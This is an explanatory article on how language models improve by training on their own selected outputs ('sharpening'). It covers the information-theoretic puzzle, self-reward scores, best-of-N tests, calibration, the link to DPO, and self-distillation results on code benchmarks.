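# Self-improvement by distribution sharpening in language models, and its link to on-policy preference learning

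## What it means for a model to sharpen its own outputs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then usually train it further on human demonstrations or judgements. Self-improvement is a further stage in which the training material comes from the model itself. Developers have the model produce several answers to each question, select some using a score computed from the model, and train it to make those more likely, without supplying the correct answers. Models have improved at arithmetic and reasoning tasks this way. One explanation is sharpening, in which training moves probability toward answers that the model already scores highly but seldom produces.

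### Responses and their probabilities

Given a prompt $x$, a model writes a response $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the complete response is the product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(y_h\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{h-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $H$ is the number of tokens. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer (200 tokens with probability 0.95 each give about 0.000035), so researchers work with its logarithm. This log-likelihood is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response.

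Sampling draws each token at random according to these probabilities, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each position. Neither method searches for the most likely complete response, which matters for much of what follows.

The simplest way to change the probabilities is supervised fine-tuning, which takes prompts $x_i$ with target responses $y_i$ and adjusts the model to maximize $\sum_i \log \pi(y_i\mid x_i)$. People usually write the targets, but in self-improvement they are sampled from the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the trained model that the process starts from. Fine-tuning on all of these samples would only add noise, because the distribution that best fits them is $\pi_{\text{base}}$ itself. Any systematic change has to come from selecting which samples to train on.

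### The information puzzle

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, seems to rule out any benefit. Let $W$ be the facts one would like a model to get right, $M$ the base model and $M'$ the retrained model. If $M'$ depends on $W$ only through $M$, then

$$I(W;M')\le I(W;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Sampling, scoring and retraining are all processing in this sense. So a model that trains on its own outputs cannot end up with more information about the right answers than it had at the start.

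The suspicion that a trained network holds more information than its plain outputs reveal predates today's language models. It comes from distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, called soft targets, rather than a single correct label. On a speech recognition task, a network trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% test accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets, compared with 58.9% for a network trained on all the data. The probabilities on the wrong labels evidently carried a lot of information. However, the teacher had seen data that the student had not, so the gain was not paradoxical.

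In self-distillation, a student can outperform a teacher with the same architecture, as the "born-again" networks of 2018 showed, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026).

Language models still needed a way to select good responses without an answer key. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced a simple method that samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and takes the answer that most of them reach. They also suggested treating low agreement among the samples as a sign of low confidence.

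Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used majority voting to select training data. They sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each training question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the model on every chain that ended in the majority answer, right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy with one response per question rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. This was nearly as high as the 74.4% that a majority vote over many samples had scored before training.

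Majority-vote accuracy also rose, from 74.4% to 82.1%, and training the model to give its old majority answers in single responses does not by itself explain that gain. Part of the reason may be that wrong majority answers added fewer examples to the training set, since Huang, Gu and colleagues found that fewer chains tended to support them. They also found that voting now worked best at a sampling temperature of 1.2, up from 0.7, and took this as a sign that training had reduced the entropy (the spread) of the model's outputs. This is roughly what one would expect if training had concentrated probability on responses the model could already produce.

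The training questions may also have given the model new information, since people wrote them, even though their answers were not included. Huang, Gu and colleagues ran a variant in which the model generated most of its own training questions from ten real ones. Single-response accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.2%, a little over half of the original gain. Real questions clearly help, but the model still improves considerably with very few of them.

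### Why the gain can be computational

The inequality bounds information, but a benchmark measures how often a model produces the right answer, so its score can rise without any new information. For example, the number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, so someone who works out that they are 89 and 97 has gained no information in the technical sense. They have still done something useful, and they had to search for the factors, whereas checking them takes one multiplication.

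Huang, Block and colleagues (2024; ICLR 2025) apply this reasoning to self-training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They argue that the base model contains "hidden knowledge" and that self-improvement makes it easier to access. They locate this knowledge in the difference between scoring and generating, since it is often easier to recognize a good response than to produce one. The base model can therefore check its own responses, and training can build the results into the model. They call this last step amortization, meaning that a computationally intensive search happens once, during training, and later users get its benefit from a single sample.

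When the score is the model's own log-likelihood, finding the best response can be much harder than scoring one. Scoring a given response takes one pass through its tokens, and so does drawing a sample. Finding the most probable response is provably NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The proof builds a toy model that is trivial to sample from but whose most likely response solves max-cut, a hard graph problem. Solving max-cut means dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the toy model, every token except the last two is a coin flip that assigns one node to a group. The more links run between the groups, the more likely the next-to-last token is to take a certain value, and the last token's probabilities favor responses with that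 value. The most likely complete response therefore gives the best division.

The proof shows that a model can rank an answer first even when no efficient procedure reliably finds it. This is a worst-case result about an artificial construction, and it does not show that real prompts are nearly as hard. If the most likely response to a prompt is not too rare, drawing enough samples will produce it, and the theorems on sampling are largely about how many samples are enough.

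Computation can create information, if information is measured by the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure. It argues that classical information theory gives odd results because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For example, AlphaZero reached superhuman play in board games from the rules and a short learning algorithm, without learning from human games, yet by the classical accounting it learned almost nothing. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) explains that an earlier measure, predictive V-information, also allows computation to create information.

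*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical of open-ended self-improvement, but it also accepts that extra computation can improve access to a fixed stock of information, up to a ceiling set by that stock. Together, these arguments remove the objection that self-training is impossible in principle. They do not show that the search will find anything useful in a particular model, which has to be tested.

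### The definition of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues start from a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$, a score for each response that comes from the base model alone. Log-likelihood is one choice, and agreement with other samples or a grade from the model acting as judge are others. Test suites, answer keys and human ratings do not qualify. (Methods that use such outside feedback typically do better, as the same paper acknowledges, but the feedback can be expensive to get.) Sharpening is then any process that tilts the base model toward responses with higher self-reward, with the ideal result

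$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x).$$

A separate claim, called the sharpening mechanism, is that the responses with the highest self-reward also do best on the task. But a response with high self-reward can still be wrong. If a model is confidently wrong about something, sharpening will make it wrong more consistently.

Their theory mostly uses the simplest score, $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. The target is then the top response, the complete response to which the base model gives the highest probability. Write $y^\star(x)$ for it, or for the set of them if there is a tie. A model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened relative to $\pi_{\text{base}}$ if

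$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the prompts come from. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, for instance, the model must put at least 90% of its probability on the top response for at least 95% of prompts. The definition contains no reference to correctness. It also keeps the base model as the yardstick throughout, so $y^\star$ does not move as training proceeds.

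Entropy minimization, an older line of work, resembles sharpening in that it trains a classifier to be more confident on unlabelled data. Huang, Block and colleagues point out that this work mostly concerned image recognition, where there are few possible outputs, so the top label is easy to find and any benefit has to be statistical. With language, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so finding the top response becomes the obstacle.

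Huang, Block and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the top response whenever that response has probability above 1/2. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, none of them above 1, so if the product exceeds 1/2, every factor does too. Each token of the top response is therefore more probable than any alternative at that position, and greedy decoding picks it. So it can be enough to sharpen a model only until $\delta$ falls below 1/2, because greedy decoding will then return the top response.

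At or below 1/2 the guarantee fails, and a small example shows how. Suppose that one prompt has only three possible complete responses:

| Response | First token | Final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | 15 | 0.4 |
| B | X | 12 | 0.3 |
| C | X | 12 | 0.3 |

A is the most likely response, with probability 0.4, while B and C each have probability 0.3. But the first token is X with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, so greedy decoding starts with X and can then produce only B or C. We can't tell from these probabilities whether 15 or 12 is correct.

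### Rewards, preferences and DPO

Fine-tuning on selected samples uses the score only to decide what goes into the training set. Reinforcement learning uses the score directly, by adjusting the model so that the responses it samples earn a higher reward on average. The usual version for language models adds a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

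$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the log-likelihood of responses sampled from $\pi$ is higher under $\pi$ than under the base model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that separation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model where the reward is accurate, and it stops the outputs from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

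This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is $\pi_r$ because, for each prompt, the objective can be written as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where the first term does not depend on $\pi$ and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi_r$. If one response's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e$, about 2.7. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. With a self-reward in place of $r$, that limit is the sharpening target.

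Often there is no numerical reward to start from, only judgements that one response is better than another. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It assumes that each response has an underlying reward and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance. Before 2023, the standard procedure was to use this formula to fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against the reward model.

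Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for $\pi_r$ backwards, which gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the probabilities of the two responses under the two models:

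$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each training step raises the log-likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and is weighted more heavily when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

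The original form of DPO draws response pairs once, from the starting model, and trains on that fixed set. As training proceeds, the model's outputs drift away from the responses in those pairs. On-policy methods therefore draw new pairs from the current model, and Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) also adds a term that encourages exploration.

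## Choosing the model's own score and checking that it tracks correctness

Sharpening starts with choosing a self-reward, and two reasonable choices can favor different answers. In the three-response example, ranking by log-probability selects A, whose answer is 15, but a majority vote selects 12, because B and C both give that answer and have a combined probability of 0.6. Sharpening the same base model on the same prompt could therefore teach it either answer, depending on the self-reward.

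### The main scores and what they favor

Most self-rewards use numbers that the model already computes while generating. Here $\pi_h(v)$ is the probability that the base model gives to token $v$ at position $h$, given the prompt and the response so far. The response has $H$ tokens, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens.

| Self-reward | Formula | Tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\sum_h \log\pi_h(y_h)$ | Short responses |
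| Length-normalized log-probability | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \log\pi_h(y_h)$ | Long or repetitive responses |
| Token entropy (negated) | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h\sum_v \pi_h(v)\log\pi_h(v)$ | Repetitive responses |
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{HV}\sum_h\sum_v \log\big(V\,\pi_h(v)\big)$ | Responses that leave most tokens very unlikely at each step |
| Majority vote | $\sum_{y':\,\text{ans}(y')=\text{ans}(y)}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)$ | Common final answers, whatever the reasoning |
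| Model as judge | The model's grade for $y$ when prompted to assess it | Depends on the grading prompt |

Each extra token lowers a response's log-probability, or at best leaves it unchanged, so scoring by log-probability tends to favor short responses. A response of 20 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a log-probability of about −4.5, whereas one of 200 tokens with probability 0.95 each has about −10.3. The short response is over 300 times as likely, although each of its tokens is less likely. Some researchers reward the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which gives the same ranking and the same bias. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that reward, and the model's responses became too brief.

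Dividing by length reverses the comparison, since the average per token is −0.22 for the short response and −0.05 for the long one. (Choosing the lowest perplexity is equivalent, because perplexity is the exponential of minus this average.) But repetition can now raise the average, because a model that has started repeating a phrase tends to predict the next repetition with near certainty. Training on this score, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy, gave them repetitive text, as did training on token entropy. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found a related problem without any training. Among Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to fairly hard competition mathematics problems, the average log-probability tended to favor those that gave no usable answer. Many of these repeated themselves, stopped early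 or ran on far too long.

Token entropy and self-certainty are computed from the probabilities of all tokens at each position, not just the sampled one. When the probabilities are concentrated, entropy is low and self-certainty is high, but the two measures can disagree about which of two positions is more confident. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. At the first position, the top token has probability 0.9 and the other three share the rest equally. At the second, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01. The first position is more confident by entropy, which is lower there (0.43 against 0.70), but the second is more confident by self-certainty (1.32 against 1.19), because self-certainty gives all tokens equal weight and two of them are very unlikely there. This equal weighting seems to make self-certainty less sensitive to response length in practice. Kang and colleagues plotted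 their scores against response length on a set of mathematics problems, and all except self-certainty rose with length.

Majority vote adds up the probability of all responses that share a final answer, so differences in wording don't split the vote. Computing the full sum is infeasible, so one estimates it by sampling $N$ responses and counting how many give each answer. This requires answers that a program can extract and compare, which rules out most code and prose, although He and colleagues list a variant that groups responses by meaning and scores each response by the size of its group. Majority vote also can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess at the same answer.

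Huang, Block and colleagues did not test a model as a judge, but Kang and colleagues tested a similar method, universal self-consistency. It gives the model all of its own samples and asks it to pick the most consistent one. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.3% with 8 samples to 85.7% with 64. On code generation, the method did worse than greedy decoding with this model but better than greedy decoding with a 32-billion-parameter model, so judging probably requires a fairly capable model.

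Judges may also be biased toward their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. It is probably safer to show the judge a response as if someone else had written it.

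### When sharpening raises accuracy

Whichever score one picks, sharpening only helps if a higher score goes with a better chance of being right. The formula for the optimum of the KL-penalized objective makes this precise. It multiplies each response's base probability by $\exp(r_{\text{self}}/\beta)$, so $t=1/\beta$ measures how strongly one sharpens. Take a single prompt, let $c(y)$ be 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, and let $a$ be the probability that the sharpened model answers correctly. As $t$ grows, the probability of each response changes at a rate equal to that probability times the gap between its self-reward and the average self-reward. Adding this up over the correct responses gives

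$$\frac{da}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}(c,\,r_{\text{self}})=a(1-a)\big(\bar r_{\text{right}}-\bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average self-rewards of correct and wrong responses under the sharpened model. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give the covariance formula for log-probability, and the same steps work for any fixed self-reward.

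A little more sharpening helps on a prompt exactly when correct responses score higher on average than wrong responses to the same prompt, and hurts when they score lower. Accuracy doesn't change on prompts the model always or never gets right, because $a(1-a)$ is zero. Comparisons between different prompts don't enter the formula.

The formula describes a small step of sharpening, but the end point depends only on which response scores highest. Suppose a model has six equally likely responses, three correct with a score of 5 each and three wrong with scores of 6, 1 and 1. The correct ones score higher on average (5 against 2.7), so mild sharpening raises accuracy. Strong sharpening lowers it, because the probability concentrates on the response with a score of 6, which is wrong.

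He et al. tested whether the model's score tracks correctness by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with length-normalized log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, the correctness of the greedy answer did not change, and the model just became more confident in it. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the highest-scoring sample was usually correct during training. For the one that got worse, it alternated between correct and incorrect.

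### The best-of-N test

One can check whether the self-reward tracks correctness before training, using a few hundred prompts with known answers that serve only to measure accuracy. For each prompt, one samples $N$ responses at temperature 1, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and records whether it is correct. As $N$ grows, the selected response approaches the one a fully sharpened model would give, so the test previews the target of training.

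Best-of-N accuracy needs to be compared with both a single sample at temperature 1 and greedy decoding. If best-of-N beats the single sample, the score carries some information about correctness. That alone doesn't justify training, because greedy decoding, the more demanding baseline, often beats temperature-1 sampling too and generates only one response.

Huang, Block and colleagues ran the test with log-probability as the score on seven general models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. All seven had already gone through instruction tuning. There were six tasks:

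- GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set
- MATH, a set of harder competition problems, restricted to those with numerical answers
- ProntoQA, which asks true-or-false questions about chains of logical steps
- college biology, physics and chemistry, three multiple-choice subsets of a general knowledge test called MMLU

They took the first 256 examples for each task, put one worked example in the prompt and capped responses at 512 tokens. They drew up to 50 responses per prompt, simulated smaller values of $N$ by subsampling, and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. A separate experiment used a Llama-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for GameOf24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

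Best-of-N beat temperature-1 sampling for every combination of model and task. Its results against greedy decoding were mixed. Each model improved on at least one task and each task showed an improvement for at least one model, though this would be true even if only seven of the 42 combinations improved. Huang, Block and colleagues report that best-of-N often improves on greedy decoding, which is a fair summary, but a new combination may not show the same gain.

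Accuracy and log-likelihood mostly stopped rising at an $N$ of around 10 to 20. The test therefore takes fairly little compute, since 20 samples for each of 256 prompts is about 5,000 responses.

Huang, Block and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy sometimes fell as $N$ increased. Llama-3.2-3B already did poorly on some tasks, and its log-probabilities gave no useful signal about which responses were right. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the step-by-step reasoning, and the model does worse without it. If the average length of the selected responses drops as $N$ grows, that points to length bias, which another score may fix. If length stays steady and accuracy still falls, the model's log-probabilities may not distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

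Length-normalized log-probability and majority vote also beat both baselines on a range of combinations, and their gains were generally larger than those from plain log-probability. Huang, Block and colleagues also used the answer key to check how often at least one of the 50 responses was correct, and found that one nearly always was. This is stronger evidence of room for a better score on the mathematics problems than on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, where lucky guesses inflate the figure. With four options, 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

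Kang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with self-certainty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their percentages for MATH and for CRUXEval, which asks for the output of short programs, show how much the choice of score matters:

| How the answer is chosen | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 | CRUXEval, N = 8 | CRUXEval, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.96 | 47.96 | 39.88 | 39.88 |
| First sample with a usable answer | 49.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 | 42.93 |
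| Highest self-certainty | 54.63 | 56.70 | 45.38 | 45.83 |
| Majority vote | 58.60 | 63.40 | 47.58 | 50.42 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.86 | 64.10 | 47.93 | 50.85 |

Majority vote clearly beats self-certainty, which clearly beats greedy decoding. The last row combines the two methods by weighting each response's vote by $(N-r+1)^p$, where $r$ is its self-certainty rank and $p=1.2$. Setting $p=0$ recovers the plain majority vote, and a very large $p$ recovers best-of-N. The combination improves on majority vote by less than one percentage point, so most of the useful signal seems to be in the agreement between samples.

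The method for combining scores also matters. When Kang and colleagues chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64, well below greedy decoding. This drop would be expected if a rare answer can be chosen because of a single unusually confident sample, which becomes more likely with more samples.

In a separate comparison on newer mathematics problems, self-certainty was the only score that kept improving up to 64 samples, while the others leveled off or declined after 16. All the scores look somewhat better here than they would in a raw test. Kang and colleagues first discarded responses without a usable answer, which average log-probability tends to favor. They also sampled at temperature 0.6, which removes some of the worst responses before selection.

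Greedy decoding is not always a stronger baseline than a single sample. Kang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, on moderately hard MATH problems. Greedy decoding scored 77.5%, the first usable sample 81.4%, self-certainty with 64 samples 84.1%, and majority vote 87.6%. Comparing self-certainty only with greedy decoding would therefore have overstated its benefit, though these results come from a single trial.

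### How well confidence tracks correctness

Huang, Block and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of correct and wrong responses. In the four combinations they plotted, correct responses tended to have higher log-probability, though the difference was hard to see on ProntoQA. But the plots pool responses to many prompts, and responses to easy questions are both more likely and more often correct than responses to hard ones. The pattern can therefore appear even if log-probability can't rank the responses to any single question.

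Zenn and Geiping separated the two effects, using six benchmarks and models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Across the questions in a benchmark, more likely responses were usually correct more often. They then correlated log-probability with correctness among 32 responses to each question. These correlations were spread roughly evenly around zero, and only MATH500, a subset of MATH, had a positive average. Majority voting usually did worse when votes were weighted by probability.

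The covariance formula requires this comparison, so the result is evidence against using log-probability as a self-reward outside mathematics. The test may understate the correlation somewhat, because Zenn and Geiping drew the 32 responses at a temperature of 0.25. Those samples vary less than samples at temperature 1, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, best-of-N and the other methods they tried did not reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling across benchmarks.

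They did find that log-probability was more informative where the model was already accurate. Across benchmarks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its log-probabilities was 0.66 for models with only pretraining and 0.59 for models with further training. The same tendency appeared across individual questions, though with large overlaps. This fits the failure of Llama-3.2-3B and suggests that sharpening on log-probability tends to work best where the model has less room to improve.

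The evidence on agreement between samples is more encouraging. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and treated the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where that share is 70%. They ran over 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, with models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Pretrained-only models were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

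If the model is calibrated, majority vote is the most accurate method on average for prompts like the three-response example. Over many such prompts, the answer with a 60% share is right 60% of the time, so majority vote scores 60%. A single sample scores at most $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$, and choosing the most likely response, which gives the other answer, scores at most 40%. On prompts of this kind, sharpening toward the majority answer therefore raises accuracy, while sharpening toward the most likely response lowers it.

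Pretrained-only models were underconfident when using chain-of-thought reasoning on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, although it often made up only a modest share of the samples. This is close to ideal for majority voting, which can improve a lot on single samples because it picks the right answer even when many samples are wrong.

Further training often worsens calibration. Many of the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were significantly better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO. Their explanation is that next-token training penalizes miscalibration, while maximizing a reward does not. For example, a model that gives its most common answers 70% probability when they are right 60% of the time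 could lower its next-token loss by shifting some probability away from them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, which penalizes a confident wrong guess no more than declining to answer.

The damage seems at least partly reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning on the same data raised accuracy, but the model became no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

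An overconfident model can still rank the right answer first. If the most common answer has a 95% share and is right 70% of the time, majority vote still picks the best available answer on most questions, but sharpening has little probability left to move, and the errors are already nearly fixed. Zenn and Geiping found that log-probability tracked correctness across questions more consistently in models with further training than in pretrained-only ones, which they note is surprising. This is compatible with the calibration results, because calibration measures whether a 70% share means 70% accuracy, while a correlation measures only whether higher scores go with more correct answers. The two sets of results also use different scores.

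Agreement among answers is a good guide to correctness when correct answers cluster and wrong ones scatter, according to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. It may therefore fail on questions that invite a popular misconception, because the wrong answers can agree too. Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from such questions, but they did not test it.

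Agreement can also depend on the question's wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the pretrained version. Fifty samples from a single wording may therefore overstate how settled an answer is. One method that He and colleagues list addresses this by also taking a majority vote over answers to a rephrased question.

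## Fine-tuning on the model's best own samples

The simplest way to sharpen a model is to sample responses from it, keep those with the highest self-reward, and fine-tune on them. The results depend on the sampling and selection methods, because a model has nothing to learn from its own unselected samples.

### Why unselected samples teach nothing

Suppose one samples responses from the base model at temperature 1 and fine-tunes on all of them. With unlimited samples, the average loss on a prompt $x$ is

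$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi_{\text{base}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the base model's responses to that prompt. Training can't change $H$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two models agree. The base model is therefore already the best possible solution.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, reach the same conclusion from the training updates. Each sample pushes the model's parameters in the direction that makes that sample more likely. At the start of training, the average push is

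$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. (They give the argument for a single token, but it works the same way for a complete response.)

Real training sets are finite, so the pushes don't cancel exactly. If a model is flexible enough to fit $K$ samples per prompt perfectly, each response's probability after training is its share of those samples. That share equals the original probability on average over the random draws, so expected accuracy stays the same.

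However, training on $K$ samples makes the model's responses less varied. The chance that two responses differ falls, on average, to $1-1/K$ times its previous value. In the earlier three-response example, where A has probability 0.4 and B and C have 0.3 each, it falls from 66% to an average of 59% after training on ten samples. Ten samples also miss a response with probability 0.01 about 90% of the time, and the trained model would then never produce it. Actual fine-tuning fits its data much less exactly, so the loss in one round is smaller. Still, a drop in entropy after self-training is weak evidence of sharpening, since random drift also causes one.

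### Drawing the samples differently

Changing the sampling temperature gives the model something to learn, though possibly nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues show that if one samples training data at temperature $T_{\text{train}}$ and fits it perfectly, decoding the trained model at $T_{\text{eval}}$ is the same as decoding the base model at $T_{\text{train}}\times T_{\text{eval}}$. Changing the base model's decoding temperature would therefore have the same effect without training.

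Truncation restricts sampling at each position to the most likely tokens, either a fixed number of them (top-$k$) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (top-$p$). A model trained on truncated samples learns to give the excluded tokens very little probability.

Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on code. They took about 10,000 competitive programming problems, drew one solution to each from the model, and fine-tuned on the solutions without running or checking them. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the sampling temperature was 1.6, with top-$k$ of 20 and top-$p$ of 0.8. The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from early 2025. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct:

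| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

The gains for the two Qwen instruct models are large. Some of the other gains are small for a test of 131 problems, where 2.1 points is about three problems. On an older set of 374 problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 points, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct still gained 8.5.

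Their explanation is that code has some positions where only one token is correct and others, such as the start of a function, where several tokens lead to workable solutions. A toy model with 16 tokens illustrates how truncation affects each kind. At a position with one correct token, that token starts at 75% and the rest of the probability is spread thinly. Truncation leaves only two tokens and raises the correct one to 94.8%. At a position with several near-equal options, five tokens survive and the correct one rises only from 14.8% to 16.9%. The trained model makes fewer errors where only one token is correct, so one can decode it at a higher temperature to get more variety elsewhere.

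This is not quite sharpening in the sense used so far, because nothing scores complete responses. Pass@5 also rose more than pass@1 for all four Qwen models, which would be unexpected if training had only concentrated probability on a top response.

Zhang and colleagues argue that decoding alone can't match the gain from fine-tuning. When they varied the temperature of Qwen3-30B-Instruct without fine-tuning, otherwise following its recommended settings, pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. But this temperature sweep doesn't test a decoder that truncates twice, first with the training settings and then with the evaluation settings. Such a decoder would reproduce a perfectly trained model, because that model's probabilities at each position would depend only on the base model's probabilities there. Some of the gain may therefore be available without training.

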